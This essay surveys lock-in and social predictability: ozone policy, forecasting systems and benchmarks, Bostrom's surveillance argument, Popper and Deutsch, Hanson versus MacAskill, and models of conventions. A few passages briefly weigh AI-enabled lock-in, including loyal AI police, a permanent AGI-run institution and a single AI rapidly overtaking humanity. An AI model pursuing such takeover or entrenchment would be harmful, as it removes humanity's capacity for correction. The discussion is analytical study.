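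Measurement had a clearer effect after 1987. An expedition to Antarctica that year found high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988, an international review of existing measurements concluded that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and much of Asia, and that CFCs and related gases were the cause. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither the hole nor the losses elsewhere. Governments responded by phasing out the gases faster and extending the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90. Benedick says the treaty's designers intended expert panels to review the evidence regularly so that governments could adjust the limits as uncertainty narrowed.

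In the ozone case, society had everything it needed to correct its course. The measurements showed the error, and scientists noticed it. Industry developed substitutes within a few years, although European governments and companies had insisted that these were unavailable or too expensive. The treaty gave governments a way to make everyone switch. But people are harder to learn about than ozone, because a wrong forecast about a job applicant can be self-fulfilling, while a wrong forecast about the atmosphere doesn't change its chemistry.

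The ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its peak, 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, against an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. One mild year is weak evidence of a trend, but the 2022 scientific assessment also projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports. However, WMO warns that the ability to track this recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Scientists might then take longer to notice if a factory started making CFCs again.

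### AI tools for checking claims

The ozone researchers lost time because one group had data that another group needed. In an essay on how AI could change people's ability to work out what is true, Forethought suggests that AI could help specialists share knowledge much faster and make far more checking practical. A browser might highlight persuasive but misleading language, show corrections from other readers, and trace any claim to its origin. Readers could look up how reliable a politician's past statements were. Anyone could get forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters, and standard tests would compare AI systems' honesty and accuracy.

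Tracing claims might also weaken the feedback loop between chatbots and their users. A gardener who asks about coffee grounds could see that the chatbot's answer came partly from her own earlier conversation, and give it less weight. Forethought expects this kind of tool to favour honest people, because provenance is hard to fake.

The essay discusses the risks at length. People might trust an early, flawed tool so much that a better one couldn't replace it, or rely on a tool without being able to tell that it was misleading them. They might also lose the ability to think critically. Forethought argues that good tools help people recognise and build better ones, while bad tools make this harder, so small early differences could grow. It thinks there is a real chance that society will get stuck with either very good or very bad ways of finding things out. It supports this mainly with historical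 comparisons, such as the Scientific Revolution and cults that cut their members off from outsiders. Most of the tools are still ideas, and nobody knows whether the people who most need them would use them.

### A proposal to forecast the whole planet

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes collecting the world's forecasts in one public system. Any person, organisation or AI could register a forecast with its date, place, probability, assumptions and sources. The system would record which forecasts rely on which others, so that copies aren't counted as independent forecasts. It would then combine the forecasts in large simulations that produce several possible futures. For example, someone could ask about rush-hour traffic in Beijing on a July evening in 2050 and see the most likely answer, the alternatives and the reasons for each.

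Because forecasts about 2050 can't be checked until then, Zhang and colleagues propose scoring long-range forecasts at intervals, using early indicators and agreement with later forecasters, and letting people sell their positions as traders sell futures contracts. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. The price of a wheat contract has to match the price of wheat when the contract expires, but no outcome constrains the price of a forecast about 2050 before that year. A forecaster might therefore do well just by guessing what other people will come to believe.

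Zhang and colleagues also expect forecasts to change the future more as trust in the system grows. A gloomy forecast could cause panic or resignation and so come true. A forecast that governments adopt as a target could prove false because people respond to it, and repeated failures would destroy trust in the system. To limit both problems, Zhang and colleagues would show several scenarios side by side and phrase forecasts conditionally, for example by describing what will happen if nobody acts.

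Conditional forecasts discourage fatalism, but they can be hard to check. If the system predicts that a city will run out of water unless it builds a reservoir, and the city builds one, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Researchers could compare the city with similar cities that didn't build reservoirs, but they can't check a forecast about the whole planet this way because they have no similar planet for comparison.

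If most forecasters use similar AI models, they could also make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues propose extra rewards for forecasters whose errors differ from everyone else's, along with competing simulators and a right for dissatisfied users to take the data and start a rival system. They worry that whoever runs the system could claim to speak for humanity. They describe governing it as unknown territory because nothing like it has ever existed.

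### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Preventing some catastrophes may require knowing what individual people are doing. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need rare materials and large facilities. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home from ordinary materials.

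If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter people who are willing to die, so the police would have to know about nearly every attempt in advance.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing crimes and solving problems that need global cooperation. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Humanity might recover from that, so devastation is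 not always lock-in, but it could not recover from a weapon that killed everyone.

To show what prevention might take, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone constantly wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. This would make people's actions far more predictable to those in charge, and other writers fear that such predictability will lead to lock-in.

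Bostrom shares much of this fear. He warns that the same powers could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew they were being recorded might also stop saying anything unconventional. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for surveillance and global government, to be weighed against these dangers. He also discusses delaying the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. The strength of the case for surveillance depends on how likely a black ball is and how likely rulers are to abuse their powers, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

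### When people are better off not knowing yet

Good's theorem concerns a single decision-maker. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can make a whole group worse off even when it is free and accurate. In a simple version of his argument, a storm will destroy the harvest of one of two farmers, with equal odds for each. That farmer will have 0 and the other will have 100. Each gets utility $\sqrt{x}$ from an amount $x$, so both dislike risk.

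If they agree beforehand to share whatever is left, each is certain to get 50, which gives a utility of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07. If a perfect forecast reveals the loser before they have agreed, the lucky farmer no longer has a selfish reason to share, so one of them gets a utility of 10 and the other gets 0. Before such a forecast, each farmer's expected utility is therefore only 5. The forecast would do no harm if they had already signed a binding agreement, and it could be valuable if it helped them save some of the crop.

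Good's theorem still applies to one farmer who can see the forecast in secret. She shares if she will lose and refuses if she will win, which raises her expected utility to about 8.54 and cuts her neighbour's to about 3.54. But if he knows she has looked, he will take her offer to share as a sign that his own harvest is safe, and turn it down. Both then return to an expected utility of 5. The theorem no longer applies because her neighbour's response to her looking changes what each act is worth, which the theorem assumes can't happen.

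Health insurance faces the same problem. If a cheap genetic test told everyone who would develop an expensive disease, people with good results could leave the scheme, and those with bad results might have to pay almost the full cost of their treatment. Governments can prevent this by making everyone contribute, but voters who already know their results may be less willing to support such a law.

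Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argue in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people find it easier to agree on fair constitutional rules when they can't tell whom the rules will favour, a condition known as the "veil of uncertainty". Two parties that don't know which of them will be in power in twenty years both have a reason to protect the opposition, but a party that can reliably predict it will win every election doesn't. Accurate forecasts could therefore make faulty rules easier to notice but harder to change, even if nobody is surveilled, deceived or mistaken.

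People can sometimes agree on a rule even when they know how it will affect them. European chemical companies knew that limits on CFCs would cost them money, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem". The treaty still succeeded, helped by a fund for poorer countries. When a reform brings large enough benefits, the winners can compensate the losers. Legislators can also restore some uncertainty by passing a rule that takes effect in twenty years, since few of them can know whether it will help or hurt them by then.

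## The view that societies stay too unpredictable to be locked in

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that no amount of information would let anyone forecast the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked *historicism*, his name for the belief that history follows laws or patterns that reveal humanity's future. One of his main targets was Marxism, which predicted that capitalism would collapse and socialism would replace it. Popper's argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone could lock in a civilisation, since rulers can hardly guard against discoveries they can't foresee. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a common version of this doubt, which holds that over a long enough time the effects of anything people do now will "wash out", with human extinction as the one exception.

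### Popper's argument

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's own summary, which has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can do what theoretical physics does.
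5. Therefore historicism fails in its basic aim.

Thomas Malthus, for example, expected mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite, but he couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food.

This view depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper defended that claim briefly by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". For example, a mathematician who could write out next year's proof today would already have found it. Popper also held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. An AI that made forecasts for a whole society would face the same limit if its own discoveries affected what happened next.

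Popper thought historicists were wrong to expect long-range forecasts of society like astronomers' forecasts of eclipses. He argued that most scientific predictions are conditional: if one thing happens, another will follow. They produce long-range forecasts only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, and modern society is none of these. Popper accepted conditional predictions about society, including some that economists make. He concluded that governments should change one thing at a time, watch for unintended effects and adjust. Following this advice would protect a society's capacity for correction, but his argument does not ensure that governments will follow it.

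Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim about future knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. Similarly, saying that students don't know the answers they don't know doesn't show that an exam contains questions too hard for them. The article accepts that history will probably bring many surprises, but treats this as a guess from experience. It adds that people might know some things about the future even if they can't know all the important ones.

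That last point matters because lock-in requires only some features of society to become fixed. Nobody can predict what physicists will believe in 2200, but we can predict that there will be no physicists if a disaster kills everyone before then. Popper's argument also concerns predictions made from inside a society, whereas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by what an imaginary observer of millions of similar civilisations would expect. A teacher who has taken a thousand classes through the same geometry course can predict what the next class will discover, even though the pupils can't. Similarly, a civilisation might keep surprising its own members and still end up where such civilisations nearly always do.

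### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in an interview with Walker, published as *Against Bayesianism*. He points out that scientists in 1900 had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could supply energy, so no forecast of energy production could have included nuclear power. Someone who had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have predicted much less fossil fuel use and no global warming. That forecast would have failed too, because nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy. Even a prediction of Mars's orbit depends on nobody learning how to move the planet and wanting to do it.

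Deutsch calls a forecast a legitimate prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it ignores what people may learn. He therefore rejects Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. He accepts estimates of risks that scientists can calculate, such as the risk of being hit by an asteroid from the asteroid belt.

The record of forecasts about AI gives him some support. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts see the repeated underestimates as a single run of bad luck, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. But forecasters usually start from how often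 something has happened before, which may work badly when the outcome depends on new discoveries.

Probabilities for such events can still be meaningful. Few people would give even odds on a commercial fusion power plant within four years, although the outcome depends on what engineers learn.

### Whether a society that stops learning could survive

Popper and Deutsch both assume that knowledge keeps growing, but an institution might halt inquiry, or a civilisation might reach technological maturity and have nothing important left to invent. Society would then meet Popper's conditions for long-range forecasting fairly well. The permanent institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe would be isolated if it had no rivals, stationary if it stopped technological and social change, and recurrent if it kept resetting its AI systems to an earlier state. Popper's argument gives no reason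 to think such a society is impossible.

Deutsch replies that static societies don't last. Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* describes his contrast between open societies such as Athens and closed ones such as Sparta, which suppressed change. He told Walker that almost all past civilisations were static until nature or other people destroyed them, and that none lasted more than about 4,000 years. People halfway through an empire's 400 years could correctly predict that their great-great-grandchildren would suffer from the same diseases, but only if the empire survived. A little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved many of these societies.

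This history is a weaker guide to an institution run by AGI. Past civilisations had rivals and knew very little, while such an institution might have no rivals and would start with knowledge of vaccines, irrigation and asteroids. Small risks would still add up, though. If a static society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of meeting a fatal problem it can't solve, its chance of lasting 4,000 years is about 2 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the yearly risk below about 1 in 1.4 million. Nobody knows whether a society that had given up research could keep the risk that low, because the danger comes largely from problems it hasn't thought of.

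The institution's destruction would not necessarily restore an open future either. People who outlived the institution could start learning again, but if everyone died with it, the civilisation would have ended in extinction, which is itself a lock-in.

The rulers might try to stop only some kinds of inquiry, allowing research on asteroids and epidemics but not on politics or ethics. But human researchers who learn to question one thing may go on to question others. The Soviet Union needed excellent physicists but punished political dissent. Andrei Sakharov, who helped develop its hydrogen bomb, became one of its best-known dissidents. An institution with loyal AI researchers might avoid such dissent, but only if their values stayed fixed while their knowledge grew.

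Deutsch also rejects Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one. In his view, each beneficial discovery reduces the number of black balls, because fundamental knowledge helps people cope with dangers they haven't yet met. He adds that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilisation. But people have had weapons capable of doing so for less than a century, so this record is weak evidence about future weapons. Deutsch gives a good reason to think that stopping inquiry is dangerous, but that doesn't show that continuing it is safe.

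### Hanson's objections to value lock-in

Robin Hanson doubts that anyone will make society's values permanent, even with AGI. His Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reviews MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* (2022), which warns of a time when the values that control people's actions stop changing. Hanson says MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for two very different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any departure from them. In the other, competition between many independent groups in a stable universe might make the fittest values the most common, with nobody in charge.

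Hanson thinks MacAskill's case for a takeover relies too much on immortality. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely and none has taken over. Immortality doesn't keep values stable either. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software has no natural lifespan, yet it still changes and decays. MacAskill's case therefore depends on a power that both keeps its values and defeats everyone else. Hanson finds only one scenario in the book that might produce such a power, a single AI very quickly becoming far more capable than all of humanity, and he considers it unlikely. He thinks even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

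Finnveden and his co-authors answer the objection about values most directly, because their institution relies on stored copies, voting and resets as well as long life. Software decays partly because people keep changing it and the systems around it, and a dominant institution could forbid those changes. Their answer depends on solving alignment, however. MacAskill's later essay for Forethought depends less on a sudden takeover, because it adds routes to lock-in through treaties and the settlement of space. Even if aliens eventually ended a lock-in, one that lasted a billion years would still be a serious concern.

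Competition can make the future predictable even if nobody can predict what any one person or group will do. Suppose 1 per cent of people hold a set of values that gains 1 per cent a year relative to all others, perhaps because its followers have more children. After a little over 900 years, 99 per cent of people will hold it, provided the advantage persists. But a new technology or a change in the climate could favour other values, so the unpredictable discoveries Popper described may protect diversity here.

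MacAskill wants to prevent both kinds of lock-in by keeping many values alive, limiting any one country's dominance, and perhaps giving humanity centuries to reflect before it does anything irreversible. He recognises a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to avoid locking in much more. Hanson also wants more political experiments, but he thinks this plan is dangerous. A central power strong enough to restrain competition could impose its own values, and he guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. Neither has measured the two risks, but Hanson's objection shows that a plan to preserve diversity needs limits on whoever enforces it.

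### How well researchers can predict a life

Rulers who can't foresee the future of a whole society might still foresee what individuals will do. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested how well researchers could do this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data covered 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. Participants used the data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. They received the outcomes for half of the families, and 160 teams submitted predictions for the rest.

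The organisers scored each team by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average among the families whose outcomes the teams had seen. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were only about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was about 11 per cent smaller than that of someone who guessed the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

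The challenge doesn't show how well a modern surveillance state could predict outcomes. It used data on a few thousand families, which is a small sample for machine learning. The data ended six years before the outcomes and didn't include the families' messages or daily movements.

AI has since become good at predicting much smaller decisions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than specialised psychological models did.

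Predicting someone's next choice in a laboratory game is much easier than predicting the course of their life. If a life had six independent turning points and a model predicted each with 90 per cent accuracy, it would predict all six correctly only about 53 per cent of the time. Centaur is also given a person's earlier choices in the same game, whereas an eviction may depend on a landlord, an illness or a factory closure that appears nowhere in the family's records.

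### AI forecasters and public events

AI has improved quickly at forecasting public events. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters still clearly beat AI bots in a contest on the platform Metaculus, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its wider community of forecasters by April and its professionals by mid-2027.

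In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, scored slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. Overall, the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and warned that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time.

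Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams do better, and had made few updates. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but it raises a fair question about whether AI systems merely copy market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries on ForecastBench and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On ForecastBench's index, answering 50 per cent to every question scores 50. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it. If forecasters mostly repeat the market, they add little new evidence, and a market full of them could repeat its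 own mistakes.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast questions such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches but judges that AI is now close to human performance.

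These results make it hard to maintain that public events are simply unpredictable, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the next century. In a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large gain in skill, but it extends the horizon by only eight months. Nobody has yet had time to test good AI forecasters over several years.

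A government that wants to stay in power also needs to know what its own actions would cause. Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that if the president calls out the army, the regime will probably fall. The president might call out the army only when the regime is already in serious trouble, so the forecast doesn't show whether calling it out would help. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real country.

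### Predicting groups and controlling them

Someone who can't predict individuals may still predict a group very well. Suppose each of a million people has a 10 per cent chance of joining a protest, independently of the others. A government that knows only this can't say who will turn up, but it can expect 100,000 people, give or take 300. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, makes the same point with air, whose pressure, volume and temperature follow a simple law even though its individual molecules move chaotically. He argues that much of what looks unpredictable becomes regular at the right level of description. He also argues that societies and markets often show warning signs before a sudden change, though these don't reveal its exact date.

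People differ from molecules in that they influence one another. If $N$ people each join with probability $p$, and $r$ is the correlation between any two people's decisions, the typical deviation from the expected turnout is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N p (1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\,r]}$$

A correlation of 0.01 raises the deviation in the example from 300 to about 30,000. One shocking video that everyone sees could produce such a correlation. People can also read forecasts about themselves and respond, as capitalists could when they read Marx. A government might therefore predict the number of flu cases this winter much better than the size of next month's protest.

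Control may not require either kind of prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and adjusts the heating. Suppose random events push a country's politics by a typical distance of 1 unit each year, in directions nobody can foresee. If nothing pushes back, the country will typically be 100 units from its starting point after 10,000 years. If the government reverses half of the total drift each year, the typical distance stays at about 1.2 units, even though each year's events remain unpredictable.

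A ruler with loyal AI police could ban all large gatherings without knowing who would have attended, or close the borders without knowing who would have left, just as a prison wall holds people whose escape plans nobody has predicted. The low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge therefore give little reason to doubt that lock-in by force is possible.

Such rulers do need to recognise departures. A government that watches for rival parties and weapons might overlook a new religion or a way of communicating that its police can't intercept. Popper's argument applies here because rulers can't list every threat while people are still free to invent new ones.

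## Does less randomness keep a society in a bad state for longer?

Many bad arrangements survive without a ruler to enforce them. People keep using a clumsy system of measurement or paying bribes because anyone who stopped alone would be worse off. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes such norms as self-enforcing, because people want to conform as long as they expect everyone else to. If nobody gains by abandoning a norm alone, the first person to abandon it may have to do so by mistake or as an experiment. A society whose members rarely make mistakes or experiment might therefore stay in a bad state for much longer.

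### Waiting for enough people to deviate at once

Two economic models from 1993 made this idea precise. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled people who repeatedly play a coordination game, in which players do well if their choices match. Each player usually makes the best reply to what they know of other people's past choices, but occasionally makes a mistake. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, built a similar model in which a population moves towards whichever choice has been doing better, apart from random "mutations". In both models, a group that has settled on a convention can leave it only through mistakes or mutations. These eventually move the group out of any convention, but it may stay much longer in some than in others. When mistakes or mutations are very rare, the group typically spends almost all its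 time on one convention, which economists call stochastically stable.

Suppose ten farmers sell grain to one another. A sale is worth 1 to each side if both use an old measure, 2 if both use a better new one, and 0 if their measures differ. Each farmer expects the next partner to behave like a random member of the group in the last period. If three of the ten used the new measure, the expected value of a sale is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 with the new measure and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with the old one, so everyone returns to the old measure. If four used it, the expected values are 0.8 with the new measure and 0.6 with the old one, so everyone switches to the new measure. The group abandons the old measure only if at least four farmers use the new one in the same period.

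If each farmer deviates with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of this in any period is

$$P = \sum_{k=4}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\,\varepsilon^k(1-\varepsilon)^{10-k}$$

and the expected wait is $1/P$. At a deviation rate of 10 per cent, the wait is about 78 periods. At 1 per cent, it is about 500,000. Farmers who deviate a tenth as often stay with the bad measure more than 6,000 times as long.

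Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, gave a general bound on such waits. If leaving the bad convention takes $m$ deviations and leaving the good one takes more, the expected wait $W$ satisfies

$$W = O(\varepsilon^{-m})$$

As deviations become rare, the wait therefore grows no faster than $1/\varepsilon^m$. For the farmers, $m$ is 4 and the wait is roughly $1/(210\,\varepsilon^4)$, because there are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten. The wait is much longer in large groups because $m$ is larger. In a group of twenty farmers, seven have to deviate at once, and the wait at a 1 per cent rate is about 1.4 billion periods, or 4 million years if each period is a day. Ellison (1993) therefore concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines what people do in large populations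 where anyone may meet anyone.

As long as the farmers keep deviating at a fixed rate, they are not strictly locked in, because their long-run mix of conventions doesn't depend on where they started. But a wait of 4 million years is permanent for most purposes, and if they stopped deviating altogether, the bad convention would last for ever.

### When change comes faster

The very long waits depend on everyone mixing with everyone and on change happening in one jump. Suppose each of 10,000 farmers has a 10 per cent chance of deviating from the convention in any period. If they all trade with each other, just over a third of them, or 3,334, must deviate at once for the convention to change. On average only 1,000 will, so this will practically never happen. If they trade in 1,000 separate villages of ten, about 13 villages should switch in the first period, and half should have switched after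 54 periods. Real villages aren't fully separate, but *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) explains that close-knit groups can still switch quickly, and then mostly keep to the new convention even while outsiders use the old one. In Zollman's model, sparsely connected scientists can keep a neglected drug in use for a similar reason.

Ellison's 2000 paper also shows that change is quicker when it can go through intermediate conventions. The farmers might first quote every quantity in both measures, so that the change takes two deviations at each of two steps instead of four at once. If the group is as likely to fall back from the halfway point as to move on, the wait at a 1 per cent deviation rate drops from 500,000 periods to about 700. A society that allows halfway arrangements may therefore need much less randomness to change than one that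 allows only a complete switch.

Shared shocks can shorten the wait even more. According to *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, the time a population takes to settle can grow exponentially with its size when shocks affect people individually. But suppose a scandal over the old measure occurs once in 1,000 periods on average, and for one period makes every farmer as likely to deviate as not. Even if the ordinary rate of deviation stays at 1 per cent, the expected wait falls to about 1,200 periods, because most scandals trigger the switch. We can't infer much from the average rate of deviation unless we also know whether people tend to deviate together.

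Kreindler and Young found that large, fully mixed populations can change quickly too, if people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. In their model, the probability of choosing the new convention is

$$\Pr(\text{new}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(u_{\text{old}}-u_{\text{new}})}}$$

where $u_{\text{old}}$ and $u_{\text{new}}$ are the expected payoffs and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Each person who tries the new measure makes it slightly less costly for others to try. Take a very large group of farmers with the same payoffs as before, and set $\beta$ so that 5 per cent choose the new measure when nobody used it in the last round. The share then rises to 8 per cent, 9 per cent, 11 per cent and so on. It passes 40 per cent in the thirteenth round and reaches about 94 per cent in the fifteenth, without any unlikely coincidence. If the initial rate is 1 per cent instead, the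 share gets stuck just above 1 per cent.

Between these two cases there is a critical level of noise. Kreindler and Young show that below this level the wait grows exponentially with the number of people, while above it the wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on their number. In the farmers' case, the critical initial rate is about 4 per cent. A small fall in randomness can therefore make no practical difference, or it can lengthen the wait from a few dozen rounds to more than anyone's lifetime.

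### Randomness can favour the worse convention

Deviations disturb good conventions as well as bad ones. Once the ten farmers use the new measure, seven of them have to deviate in the same period to bring the old one back. On average, this takes about 860 billion periods at a 1 per cent deviation rate, but about 110,000 at 10 per cent.

Randomness also makes the average sale worth less, because people who deviate fail to match their partners. With the new measure established, a sale is worth an average of 1.96 to each side if people deviate 1 per cent of the time, 1.63 at 10 per cent and 1.07 at 30 per cent. The last figure is barely more than the 0.98 that farmers would get from the old measure if they deviated 1 per cent of the time. A group could therefore deviate often enough to be almost certain of escaping every bad convention, but gain hardly anything by doing so.

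The models also don't predict that a group will end up with the convention that is best for everyone. The group usually ends up with the one that takes more deviations to leave, which may simply be the safer one. Suppose matching on the old measure is now worth 2 and matching on the new one is worth 3. A farmer who brings the old measure to a mismatched sale can now sell the grain elsewhere for 1.5, but one who brings the new measure still gets nothing. Leaving the old measure then takes six deviations, and leaving the new one takes five. At a deviation rate of 10 per cent, the group spends about 92 per cent of its time on the old measure, even though it is worse for everyone.

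All of this assumes that people are equally likely to deviate from either convention. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that if deviation rates can differ between conventions, a suitable choice of rates can make almost any self-enforcing convention prevail in the long run (discussed in Norman 2003, *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*). Economists saw this as a serious problem for the theory, because its predictions had seemed to follow from the game alone.

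The same result is encouraging for a society that wants to correct its mistakes. People often deviate from a convention because they think it is bad, and they are less likely to abandon one that works well. If the farmers in the last example deviate from the old measure 20 per cent of the time, because it annoys them, and from the new one 5 per cent of the time, they use the new one about 99 per cent of the time. Because reasoned dissent produces deviations where they are useful, a society may need more freedom for people who have reasons to object, and the models don't show that it needs more random behaviour.

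### Slightly random bots in a colouring game

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether some randomness helps real people. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games, each played on a network of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and could change it at any time, but could see only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour, and earned more the sooner it succeeded.

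Every network had a solution, but groups often got stuck. Some neighbours still had the same colour, but each player had already chosen the colour least common among their neighbours, so nobody could improve matters alone. The group could solve it only if someone chose a colour that made things worse for a while.

In most of the games, three simple computer programs, or bots, replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot picked whichever colour reduced clashes with its neighbours, but some bots chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least connected ones or random ones. Groups of only people solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots that chose at random 10 per cent of the time held the best-connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20 games, and the median time fell to 103 seconds.

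Bots that never acted randomly reduced the number of clashes, but the clashes that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. The people around these bots also acted less randomly and got stuck. Bots that acted randomly 30 per cent of the time broke up these clashes but created so many new ones that they unsettled players across the network. Only bots that acted randomly 10 per cent of the time and held central positions reduced both the number of clashes and the time that groups spent stuck. They made well-connected people more willing to experiment and people at the edges steadier.

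This is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Of the nine combinations of noise and position, only one did significantly better than people alone (p = 0.015). If none had any effect, the chance that at least one of nine independent tests would look that good would be about one in eight. A test of all the conditions together also found a difference (p = 0.024), and the bots helped most in networks with few solutions, as expected if they were freeing stuck groups. In a further experiment, 340 people knew they were playing with bots, and solution times did not differ significantly from the earlier ones.

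The game ended as soon as a group solved it, so randomness could not spoil a solution, but societies rarely get to stop once they have found a good arrangement. Another part of the experiment suggests that knowledge can replace randomness. Instead of using bots, the researchers fixed three central positions at colours they knew belonged to a solution, and groups did about as well as with the 10 per cent bots. Randomness was useful because it did not require this knowledge of the whole network. However, people grew less satisfied with their neighbours as the bots became more random.

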